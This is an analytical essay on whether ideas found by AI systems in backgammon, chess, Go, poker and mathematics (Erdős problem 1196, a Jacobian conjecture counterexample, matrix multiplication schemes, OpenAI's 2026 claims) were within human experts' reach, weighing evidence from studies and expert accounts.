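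Poker players already knew of the "donk bet" before the program Pluribus used it, but they had rejected it as bad play. A player makes a donk bet by betting first in a new round after only calling an opponent's bet in the previous one. The name comes from "donkey", slang for a bad player. In *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (2019), Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported that Pluribus, which beat elite professionals at six-player Texas hold'em, made donk bets far more often than professionals did. Programs that calculate near-optimal strategies now recommend them in some situations. The value of a bet depends on which other hands the player would bet in the same way, because that determines what an opponent can infer. A weak player who made donk bets carelessly in 1990 was therefore making the same bets as Pluribus without its strategy.

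### Backgammon experts changed their minds twice

Backgammon players move their checkers around a track by rolling dice, and can hit a lone enemy checker to send it back to the start. After an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, the main question is how to use the 1. Players who *slot* put a lone checker on their own five-point, a valuable blocking point, and hope to cover it next turn. The opponent hits it with 15 of the 36 rolls. Players who *split* move one of their two rearmost checkers a step forward, which is much less risky.

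*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes slotting as the near-universal choice of backgammon experts over the previous thirty years. Tesauro's program TD-Gammon, which learned by playing against itself, rated splitting higher. After former world champion Bill Robertie published the program's analysis in 1992, a few top players tried splitting, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments.

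Splitting was much older than slotting, and TD-Gammon revived it after experts had dismissed it. Robertie (2006), in *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls*, writes that for at least 150 years before the 1970s players normally split with a 2-1. Keith (2006), in *Backgammon Openings*, quotes a book from 1969 that favoured the same play. Chess players who took up backgammon in the 1960s and 1970s then found that they could win by slotting and building a long blockade quickly. Their success made the older style look "antiquated and wimpy", according to The Gammon Press.

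Some top players suspected that the early programs undervalued slotting, and they turned out to be partly right. Their reason was that slotting leads more often to back games, which the early programs played badly. In a back game, a player who has fallen behind holds points deep in the opponent's territory and waits for a chance to hit.

| Opening roll | Experts in the 1970s and 1980s | TD-Gammon | Stronger programs by 2006 |
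|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | Slot | Split | Slot, by 0.004 of the stake |
| 4-1 | Slot | Split | Split, by 0.009 of the stake |
| 5-1 | Slot | Split | Split, by a slight margin |

Keith adds that the margin for the 4-1 has shrunk as programs have improved. The experts who switched to splitting with a 2-1 had adopted an AI's idea that better AIs later reversed. Experts who adopt an idea show that they trust its source, but the idea can still be wrong.

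A better candidate for a new idea comes from the final of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4. He used half the roll to hit a checker and the other half to strengthen his blockade, and three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon played out the position thousands of times and found that using the second half to move two rear checkers forward together would have gained him nearly a tenth of the stake. Tesauro found it hard to imagine a good human player choosing differently from Sylvester. However, TD-Gammon was testing its own recommendation, and the 2-1 shows that its verdicts could be wrong.

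### An ending that experts misjudged for 132 years

The chess ending of king and two bishops against king and knight is the best example of an idea that was new to experts, because they had no correct earlier version to revive. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive position with the knight near a corner. They held that the side with the bishops usually wins, but not if the defender reaches this position. According to *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983), an article in the endgame magazine *EG*, every authority since then had agreed. The magazine's editor, John Roycroft, showed in 1972 that the bishops could force the defender out of the corner. He could not tell whether the defender could then set up the same defence in another corner, though it looked possible to him. According to Next Chess Move's *Rewrite KBBKN endgame*, the grandmaster Jonathan Speelman still called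 the position "probably a draw" in 1981.

In 1983 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories used his chess computer Belle to settle the question by working backwards:

1. List every possible arrangement of the five pieces.
2. Mark those where the side with the bishops has won or can win the knight safely.
3. Mark every position where that side can move to a marked position, or where all the defender's moves lead to marked positions.
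4. Repeat the third step until no new positions appear. Any position still unmarked is not a win.

The old drawing position turned out to be lost. The bishops win from there in 45 moves, and from the worst starting positions they need 66 moves to win the knight. Roycroft divided the longest solution into five phases. In the fourth, which lasts about 23 moves, the defender repeatedly fails to set up the old defence again. Roycroft wrote that these moves were in no book, and described some as excruciatingly slow and mysterious.

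Five pieces can stand on 64 squares in about a billion ways, ignoring symmetry and illegal positions. A person checking one arrangement per second would need 34 years to go through the list once, and the method needs dozens of passes. A person could do each step by hand, but the whole calculation was impractical without a computer. The winning idea is easier to grasp. The attacker forces the defender out of the corner, then uses the bishops to stop the defence from forming in another one. Roycroft had found the first half by hand, but experts had no way to be sure that the second half always works. Grandmaster John Nunn later explained the ending for players.

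One player had won the ending in 1975. He wrote in The Spectator's *Brace of bishops* that he had no idea of the correct strategy and just crowded the king and knight into a corner. He won the knight in 25 moves. His win didn't refute the experts' verdict, because a single game tests only one defence and a good defender might have held out much longer.

Chess endgame tables for seven pieces, completed in 2012, include forced wins that take more than 500 moves. If people never find a way to summarise such a win, they will know that the position is won but not understand why. These endings are closer than any famous Go move to something people could not have reached by reasoning they could follow.

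### Did players improve because of the programs?

If experts had been about to find the programs' ideas anyway, their play should already have been improving quickly before the programs arrived. Researchers can test this by having a strong program estimate how much each human move lowers the player's chance of winning. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) applies this test to 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. Move quality changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo. Players also more often made moves that had not appeared in earlier records, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

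The review *Computers and chess masters* describes two studies of Go players. Choi and colleagues found that move quality stayed fairly stable until a free engine based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. Move quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years, with larger gains among younger players. The other study compared professionals who had access to such an engine with professionals doing military service in the Korean army, who did not. Only those with access improved significantly, so the gain probably came from the engines and not from some other change in professional Go.

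The quality of full-time professionals' play stayed nearly constant for decades, which is better evidence that ideas were out of reach in practice than any commentator's surprise. But the studies measure whole games, so they don't show which ideas the players lacked. Some of the new moves in the human records are imitation, because players copy engines' openings. Players also improve without new ideas when a program corrects their ordinary mistakes.

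Older games suggest that people were already moving slowly towards the programs' style. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes an analysis of 300 years of human games, in which an algorithm similar to AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, agreed with the players more and more often over time. Agreement then rose much faster after 2017, with the programs' help.

When Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, lost to AlphaGo in 2017, he said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". The 2025 study of Go openings reports a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, while no human has exceeded 3,900. If the ratings were directly comparable, the best human would have about one chance in 1,600 of winning a game, but the program earned its rating against other programs. In 2026 Shin Jinseo of South Korea won two of three games against KataGo with a two-stone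 handicap, which Lantz, in *Go Lives*, compares to one extra move at the start. Shin's generation learned from engines, and he played only three games, so the result can't show how far behind the best players of 2016 were. It does suggest that people can come within a small handicap of the programs after learning from them.

### Chess concepts missing from human games

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) examined the numbers that AlphaZero's neural network computes for each chess position to find ideas that people lacked. They began with positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, because ideas that only the stronger version had learned were more likely to be unusual.

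They represented a concept as a list of weights v. Let z be the numbers that the network computes for a position. The search looked for the v with the smallest total size such that

v · z(chosen line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

at every step, where the lines are sequences of moves that AlphaZero considered. The concept is then something that the plan AlphaZero chose has more of than the plan it rejected. For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.

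Many of the concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero were useless or already familiar, so they removed these with two filters. One filter tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of positions where the concept applied, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. Only 2.4% of the concepts passed this filter.

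The other filter tested for novelty by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. Schut and colleagues passed positions from both sets through the network and extracted the main patterns in its activations for each set. They tried to reconstruct each concept from the k most important patterns of each set separately. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's patterns reconstructed it better for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 1.7% of the original ones.

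An idea can pass this filter even if people had already had it. The filter compares how well two sets of games represent a concept, and positions from AlphaZero's games are likely to represent AlphaZero's concepts well. Ideas that grandmasters considered and rejected do not appear in their games, so the filter would classify them as new.

Schut and colleagues then gave puzzles based on the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster solved one set, studied AlphaZero's answers to it, and then solved a new set based on the same concepts.

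| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, got worse on two and did equally well on three. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept is one observation, the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, but the gain would still be more than two standard errors above zero.

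The study had no comparison group that practised on other hard puzzles, so the grandmasters may have just learned to look for strange moves. Answers also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's choice. Even so, the results suggest that top players can learn some ideas that are rare in human games. In an earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) called this knowledge "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

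The scores before studying are better evidence of what people could have found by themselves. The grandmasters solved a quarter of the puzzles at that stage, though some correct moves may have been natural ones they made for other reasons. The ideas also had familiar parts. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved its bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it directly. The pawn advance created a weakness that made a later queen sacrifice work. Players knew how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but the grandmaster did not combine the two in this puzzle.

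### Predicting what a person would play

The AlphaGo estimate for move 37 suggests a more general way to measure whether a move was within players' reach. Researchers can train a model on games by players of a given strength and use it to estimate how likely those players are to choose a certain move. In 2020 Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Maia, a set of nine chess models, each trained on online games by players in a different rating band. The models predicted about half of the players' moves, more than standard engines did.

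If the predicted chance of a move rises steadily from weak players to strong ones, people are moving towards the idea as they improve, and still stronger players would probably find it. If the chance stays near zero or falls, players may be learning in training to avoid the move, as they did with the early 3-3 invasion. This measures what people could have done without AI only if the models learn solely from games played before the program appeared. A model trained on recent Go games would rate the early 3-3 invasion as an ordinary move, because players have copied it.

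The models also predict choices made during a game, often within seconds. A player who has a month to study one position may choose very differently. Small predicted chances are also hard to check, because distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000 takes tens of thousands of similar positions. These models are therefore best at identifying moves that players systematically avoid. Only a test with experts could show whether they would have overcome that habit.

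### Playing a move without knowing what it is worth

Hashimoto's move from the 1930s appeared in more than 1,000 games, but professionals still thought it suitable only for special situations. One reason is that 1,000 games are too few to measure a small advantage. Over 1,000 even games, a winning percentage has a margin of error of about three percentage points, while engines often rate good opening moves only one or two points apart.

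The number of games needed to compare two moves can be calculated roughly. If a single game's result has standard deviation σ and the moves differ in value by d, a fair test needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

games with each move to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For Go, σ² is 0.25 when each player wins half the time. For backgammon, where some wins count double or triple, Keith's figures imply a σ² of about 1.9.

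| Comparison | Difference in value | Games needed with each move |
|---|---|---|
| Two Go openings | 2 percentage points | 9,800 |
| Sylvester's 4-4 and TD-Gammon's choice | Nearly 0.1 of the stake | About 3,000 |
| Splitting and slotting with a 4-1 | 0.009 of the stake | About 390,000 |
| Splitting and slotting with a 2-1 | 0.004 of the stake | About 1.6 million |

Someone who played 20 games of backgammon a day for 40 years would play 292,000 games, and about 19,000 of them would open with a 2-1. Experience could not have settled which way of playing the 2-1 was better, so experts had to rely on arguments, which were good on both sides. The popularity of each play depended partly on who was winning tournaments. TD-Gammon played about 1.5 million training games against itself, which was still not enough for it to play the 2-1 correctly.

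Whether experts had reached such an idea therefore depends on how one states it. Experts had known the idea of splitting with a 4-1 and dropped it, but no one could have established by playing that splitting is better than slotting. Many people can correctly believe such a claim without having enough evidence to change others' minds. The 1966 conjecture on primitive sets was different, because anyone who had the proof could have convinced other mathematicians within hours.

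People without computers could not in practice have reached the claim about splitting, but it did not require TD-Gammon. Tesauro notes that by 1995 players had spent several years using Expert Backgammon, a commercial program of only intermediate strength, to play out positions thousands of times. He adds that the results were usually reliable for choosing moves. With that tool, experts would probably have returned to splitting with a 4-1 within a few years, even if nobody had built a program that could beat them.

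## What do other AI results in mathematics and algorithms show?

A single proof or counterexample settles a mathematical question, whereas some backgammon openings differ so little in value that nobody could tell which is better by playing them. Checking a proof or counterexample is usually much easier than finding one, so it is often clear that an AI's result is right. The remaining questions are how close people already were to the result and what they were missing.

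### Erdős problem 1196

Alexeev and colleagues present GPT-5.4 Pro's proof of the 1966 conjecture on primitive sets, number 1196 on Bloom's website, in terms of random paths, which are probabilistic. The proof drops only one particular random experiment, which Erdős introduced in 1935, but it is often described as a departure from probability. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) contrasts the model's route with Erdős's "probability-theory-based framing", which human mathematicians had used.

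If a whole number's prime factors are written in increasing order, a *beginning* of the number is the product of the first few. The beginnings of 60 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 are 2, 4, 12 and 60. Each divides the next, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. A large random number has 15 as a beginning if it is a multiple of 15 and the other factor has no prime below 5, which has probability 1/15 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/45. The probabilities for all the members of a primitive set therefore add up to at most 1.

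The difficulty is converting the probabilities into Erdős's score, 1/(a log a). By a theorem of Franz Mertens, a number a with largest prime factor P has probability about 0.56/(a log P). If a is prime, then P = a and the probability is only 0.56 of the score, which gives the older bound of 1/0.56, or 1.78. Lichtman recovered part of that loss, lowering the bound to 1.399.

The von Mangoldt rule for choosing the next divisor loses almost nothing. Alexeev and colleagues also describe the argument as a flow, in which each number n passes an amount 1/(n log n) down to its divisors, in shares fixed by the rule, and receives almost exactly the same amount from its multiples. No member of a primitive set is downstream of another, so the members intercept separate parts of the flow. The total flow from numbers above x to numbers below x is about 1, so the score of a primitive set whose members all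 exceed x can't be much more than 1.

Using random paths in this way also had close precedents. In 1966, the year of the conjecture, David Lubell used a random chain to bound the size of a family of sets in which no set contains another, and Alexeev and colleagues describe their arguments as generalisations of his. They also point out that a theorem of Richard Stanley, combined with a standard duality argument, guarantees that every true bound of this type has a proof by random paths. A specialist who knew Stanley's theorem could therefore have known that a suitable random path existed if the conjecture was true, but people lacked the right rule for choosing it.

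Tao attributed the specialists' shared first move to "some kind of mental block", according to Scientific American. Lichtman told the magazine that he had felt since graduate school that the problems in this area belonged together, and that the new method confirms it. So at least one expert already suspected there was something more general to find.

Barreto and Price had noticed a similar block in an earlier model. According to Quanta Magazine, GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make problems seem easier than they were. For problem 1196, Price entered only the problem statement.

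People soon found more uses for the method. Sawin and Ofir Gorodetsky observed that it has analogues for polynomials and for permutations, and Przemek Chojecki used GPT-5.4 and a similar argument to answer another of Erdős's questions. The method does not seem to help with a related problem about real numbers, because they have no divisibility order for a path to follow. It is new and useful in its subject, but its parts were old, and experts could work with it as soon as they saw it.

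### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map sends a point, such as (x, y, z), to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map is reversible near that point. The Jacobian conjecture is that a polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere must be reversible as a whole, with an inverse that is also a polynomial map. Ott-Heinrich Keller posed this as a question in 1939.

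On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The map sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

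The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with a proof-checking program within two days, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

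Experts had worked on the conjecture for decades, though not always in the right direction. In 1980 Stuart Wang proved it for maps of degree 2. Two years later Hyman Bass, Edwin Connell and David Wright showed that if it fails, it fails for some map of degree 3, perhaps in many more dimensions. That gave experts good reason to study cubic maps in many variables instead of a map of degree 7 in three variables. Some people did look for counterexamples, and in 1994 Sergey Pinchuk found a map of the real plane that is not reversible although its Jacobian determinant is always positive. The determinant is not constant, so his map does not refute the conjecture.

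#### Search or insight?

The essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026) suggests that the AI combined intuition acquired in training with extensive computational search. Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) gives a reason to think that search alone would have failed. The map consists of three polynomials of degree 7 in three variables, each with up to 120 coefficients, for a total of 360. Its Jacobian determinant could have degree 18, and all 1,329 of the determinant's non-constant coefficients must be zero (Tao's post has 1,299, apparently a slip). A program that tried coefficients without further guidance would have almost no chance of finding the counterexample.

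A search is much easier if something restricts it to maps with the right structure. Tao explains one such structure:

1. Multiply a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q, both in the same two variables, to get a cubic.
2. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors. Any of them can serve as L, with the other two making up Q, so three different pairs give the same cubic.
3. Allow only pairs whose *resultant* is 1. The resultant is a number that is zero exactly when L and Q share a root. If they share none, a small change to the cubic leaves it clear which root belongs to L, so the map is reversible near every pair.
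4. The allowed pairs form a four-dimensional space, as do the cubics. Impose one linear condition on the cubic's coefficients to bring both down to three dimensions.
5. For a suitable condition, a polynomial change of variables turns the space of pairs into ordinary three-dimensional space. The result is Alpöge's map, apart from trivial changes.

Tao calls the last step a miracle and has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. But apart from symmetries there are only three kinds of linear condition, and one of them works, so a person who had reached the fourth step would have had three cases to check.

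This explanation does not show that Claude Fable 5 followed the same route or that people would have thought of it, and it wasn't a purely human effort. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) credits the first geometric explanation to Andy Jiang, who also found it with AI and posted it a day after the counterexample. Tao says he used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm calculations. Weinreich (2026), whose essay *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics, describes Tao's post as a report of AI-generated thoughts. Tao did not disclose that much AI use, but the speed of the explanation is still poor evidence of what people could have done alone.

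#### A route without AI

Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wrote that it was "not at all clear" how the example had been found, and looked for a way to reach it without AI. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) starts from the fact that no coordinate of a reversible polynomial map can be a product of two non-constant polynomials. The inverse map would turn the coordinate into a single variable, which has no such factors. Van den Essen's former student Stefan Maubach pointed out to him that one of Alpöge's coordinates does factor, as x(2 − 3xy − x²z).

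It reminded him of x + x²y, which equals x(1 + xy). This is the simplest polynomial that factors and whose partial derivatives meet a condition required of every coordinate of a map with constant determinant. A 1955 theorem of Arne Magnus rules it out in two dimensions. Van den Essen therefore tried x + x²y + x³z in three dimensions and assumed the other two coordinates contain z only to the first power. Making the simplest choice at each step left six unknown numbers, which he found from a few equations. The result was essentially Alpöge's map.

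On this account, an expert needed only a polynomial he already knew and a few pages of algebra. Van den Essen had assumed it was too much to hope that x + x²y itself could be part of a three-dimensional counterexample, but it can be, after a change of variables. However, he chose his starting point after seeing a counterexample with a coordinate of the same shape, and Alpöge's other two coordinates also contain z only to the first power. Someone without that example would have faced many equally simple choices that lead nowhere. The route shows that experts had the means to find a counterexample, but not how long they would have needed.

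Others quickly extended the result. Gallagher posted an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July, and Speyer explained them geometrically on 23 July, using the tangent lines of a curve, according to Gao (2026) in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*. Gao generalised this to every dimension above two. Weinreich counts tens of follow-up papers within a week, many written with AI's help.

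The two-dimensional case was still open in November, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026). Mathematicians now have a method and a strong reason to doubt the conjecture, but neither people nor AI systems have settled it.

### Multiplying matrices with fewer steps

In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 by 2 matrices (square grids of numbers) with 7 multiplications instead of the usual 8. The reduction grows with size because the entries can themselves be matrices. Two 4 by 4 matrices can each be split into four 2 by 2 blocks, and using Strassen's method on the blocks and again within each block product takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. A scheme works on blocks only if it never swaps the order of a product, because for matrices A times B is generally different from B times A.

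*Discovering Faster Matrix Multiplication Algorithms with Reinforcement Learning* (Fawzi and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program that treats the search for matrix multiplication schemes as a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers representing the multiplication task. Each move subtracts the contribution of one product, and the player tries to reduce the array to zeros in as few moves as possible. In arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, AlphaTensor found a scheme for 4 by 4 matrices with 47 products and reduced the number for 5 by 5 matrices from 98 to 96.

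Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, of Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria, reduced AlphaTensor's 96 multiplications to 95 within days. They transformed AlphaTensor's scheme until one of its products became unnecessary, so their improvement doesn't show that they would have reached 96 without it. The general method they published two months later is better evidence of that because it can start from the schoolbook way of multiplying.

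A scheme is a list of products. Each multiplies a combination a of entries from one matrix by a combination b of entries from the other, and adds the result to the answer with a set of weights c. If two products share the same a, one can replace

(a, b, c) and (a, b′, c′) with (a, b + b′, c) and (a, b′, c′ − c)

and the answer stays the same. The program makes such replacements at random, and occasionally two products become similar enough to merge into one. For multiplying a 4 by 4 matrix by a 4 by 5 matrix modulo 2, this took the number of products from AlphaTensor's 63 to 60. In 2025 Moosbauer and Michael Poole limited the search to symmetric schemes and found one for 5 by 5 matrices with 93 products, which works for any kind of number.

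AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, uses language models to propose changes to a program, runs each version and keeps those that score well. Novikov and colleagues reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that it had improved a search program, which then found a way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. They called this the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's 49 in this setting. The qualification "in this setting" is essential because people had long before found methods for other settings that used 48 or fewer.

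| Scheme for 4 by 4 matrices | Products | Numbers it works for | Works on blocks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | Any where ab = ba | No |
| Strassen's method used twice, 1969 | 49 | Any | Yes |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | Any where ab = ba and one can halve | No |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | Arithmetic modulo 2 | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Complex numbers | Yes |
| Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025 | 48 | Any where one can halve | Yes |

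Shmuel Winograd's scheme shows why the last column matters. To compute a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, he used (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂. This takes three products instead of two, but a₁a₂ and b₁b₂ each depend on only one matrix, so the scheme can reuse them for other entries. A 4 by 4 multiplication takes 32 products of the mixed type and 16 reusable ones, or 48 in total. Expanding the brackets gives b₂a₂ where the answer needs a₂b₂. These are equal for ordinary numbers but generally not when the entries are matrix blocks, so the scheme doesn't work for blocks.

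A small saving compounds when a scheme works on blocks, because the scheme is repeated within each block. A matrix with 4,096 rows takes six rounds of splitting into a 4 by 4 grid of blocks, so using 48 products instead of 49 in every round saves about 12% of the multiplications.

Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic obtained their version by transforming AlphaEvolve's scheme, so it isn't an independent discovery. Human-designed searches may have missed a 48-multiplication scheme because they often work modulo 2 first, where the arithmetic is simplest, and then try to convert what they find to ordinary numbers. AlphaEvolve's scheme contains halves, which don't exist modulo 2, so such a search could not have produced it.

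Nobody would work out a list of 47 or 48 such products by reasoning alone. Whether experts could have found these schemes without the AI therefore depends on whether they may still use computers. People using computers matched or beat several of AlphaTensor's results soon afterwards. Nobody had found AlphaEvolve's scheme in decades, but within weeks people had removed its need for complex numbers.

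### A computer proof from 1996

Long before language models, a computer program solved a problem that had defeated well-known mathematicians. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three rules are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "or" and "not". Two of them say that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. With + for "or" and n for "not", the third is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

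The rule is true in Boolean algebra, so the question was whether all the other laws follow from it. Neither Robbins nor Alfred Tarski, a leading twentieth-century logician, could answer this. Tarski also gave the problem to his students.

In 1996 the program EQP, written by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof after about eight days of computing. It combined equations by replacing equals with equals, kept the results that were simple enough, and repeated this until it reached its goal. Human work had made the goal much easier to reach. Steve Winker had shown that it was enough to prove that two elements c and d exist with n(c + d) = n(c), and EQP proved this.

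The proof is short enough for a person to check, but its equations are long and it is hard to see why they should be useful. Bernd Dahn published a more readable version in 1998. People could understand every step, and the method of substituting equals is taught in school algebra. They lacked the patience to try tens of thousands of unpromising equations, which a program could do with no knowledge of mathematics beyond the rules. The proof shows that a problem's age and the fame of those who failed to solve it can be very misleading guides to the ideas its solution needs.

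### Search, borrowed tools and new methods

In August 2026 Gowers observed that most of AI's successes so far were counterexamples. He attributed them to wide knowledge and a willingness to explore paths that people would think unlikely to succeed, as Gamburd reports. The Schneier on Security essay divides the results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, and says that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework. Sorting results by how someone could have found them separates the cases better, because a counterexample can come from a search or a borrowed technique.

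| Result | How it could be found | What people lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication schemes | Search | A search program suited to the right kind of numbers |
| Robbins conjecture | Search | Patience with long equations |
| Jacobian counterexample | Search among maps of a special form | The right form to search |
| Problem 1196 | Known formula used on a new problem | A different first step |
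| Unit distance counterexample | Known theory used on a new problem | A reason to look for a counterexample |

Results from search show that people could not have checked the same possibilities by hand in the same time. They are weak evidence about the limits of human thought, because people also build search programs and might have found the same answer with a slightly better one. People can also have the right idea but not carry it out because the work is too tedious. In the second batch of First Proof, one AI system used a strategy that the problem's authors had identified but found too tedious, according to Scientific American.

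When an AI's result uses a tool borrowed from another subject, that is evidence that experts overlooked the idea. It can't show that the idea was out of reach in principle, because the tool was already in print and some people understood it well. It can support the weaker claim that people would not have connected the two subjects within a certain time.

Only a new method could support a stronger claim that an AI's idea was beyond experts' reach. The method would have to contain steps that specialists could not trace to earlier work and could not easily have produced themselves. None of the cases in the table meets this standard. The random paths for problem 1196 come closest, but Lubell's proof and the von Mangoldt identity account for most of what seemed new about them.

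### OpenAI's larger claims

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results from Astra, a model it had not yet released. Quanta reports that they included solutions to three more Erdős problems. Yang-Hui He's survey *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) also lists the first example of a group that is not sofic. A group is a collection of reversible operations that one can combine, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. Mathematicians had wondered for almost thirty years whether every group is sofic. Yang-Hui He, who works in geometry, says he lacks the expertise to judge the result.

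The objections reported in the press concerned scholarship. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes the model as lagging far behind people in academic rigour. Poor scholarship doesn't make a theorem false, but it does make the theorem's origins harder to judge. A reader who isn't told what a proof borrows may mistake a known method for a new one.

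#### The Navier–Stokes equations

On 8 September, OpenAI made a much larger claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can develop an infinite speed in a finite time, and OpenAI claimed a proof that it can. Gamburd reports that about ten thousand software agents produced the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that equals one agent running for about a hundred years. The text is 166 pages long, and 616,000 lines of Lean code certify it.

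By late September nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, was considering whether to announce that the problem had "apparently been settled". In November, Yang-Hui He listed the result as unconfirmed and expected a committee to take more than a year to check it. Lean makes an error in the logic very unlikely, but it only checks the statement it is given. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the prize problem and work out what the argument does.

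Gamburd writes that the machine assembled its strategy from a human programme. For several years Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had built singular solutions, without AI, to the simpler equations of an ideal fluid, which has no internal friction. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent a year on the Navier–Stokes problem with machine assistance, and in August they carried the same programme much further. Buckmaster described their work publicly twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, and he had explained its main ideas to Tao by telephone in half an hour.

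Without OpenAI's system, people using other AI tools might well have finished soon. It is much less clear how long Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa would have taken without any AI, because going from an ideal fluid to a real one introduces friction, which tends to smooth out the behaviour they were trying to create. People had chosen the general direction, which counts against calling the strategy unlike human work. The details of the 166 pages could still contain a new method.

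#### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems from across mathematics. It had not checked all of them or translated them all into Lean. A month later, Yang-Hui He wrote that mathematicians generally agree the manuscripts range from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are wrong. This is one mathematician's impression, not a count of how many are correct.

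Feng and colleagues graded 200 solutions to Erdős problems. Only 13 correctly answered the intended question, and people had already solved nine of those 13 problems. OpenAI's newer model is far stronger, so its error rate is probably lower. But the number of its results considered new will almost certainly fall, because specialists have had only weeks to search the literature of many fields, and the most surprising manuscripts need the longest search.

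A better sample for judging AI's ability is Epoch AI's set of open problems, because experts graded each problem's importance before anyone had solved it. By autumn 2026, according to Yang-Hui He, AI had solved ten of the 49, five alone and five with people. It had solved one of the three problems graded as breakthroughs, one of the six major advances, two of the 18 solid results and six of the 22 moderately interesting ones. With such small numbers, there is no clear sign that the more important problems were harder for AI.

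#### Do any of the ideas look unlike human work?

Few cases allow a direct comparison between an AI's proof and one that a person found independently. Weinreich describes one from July 2026. Ronnie Cheng had finished a paper in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics. Before releasing it, he gave the same problem to an AI system called Danus. According to Cheng and two colleagues, Danus had no access to his proof and wrote an equivalent one. The AI had the same idea as a person in this case, but a single problem that the experimenters chose themselves can't show how often that happens.

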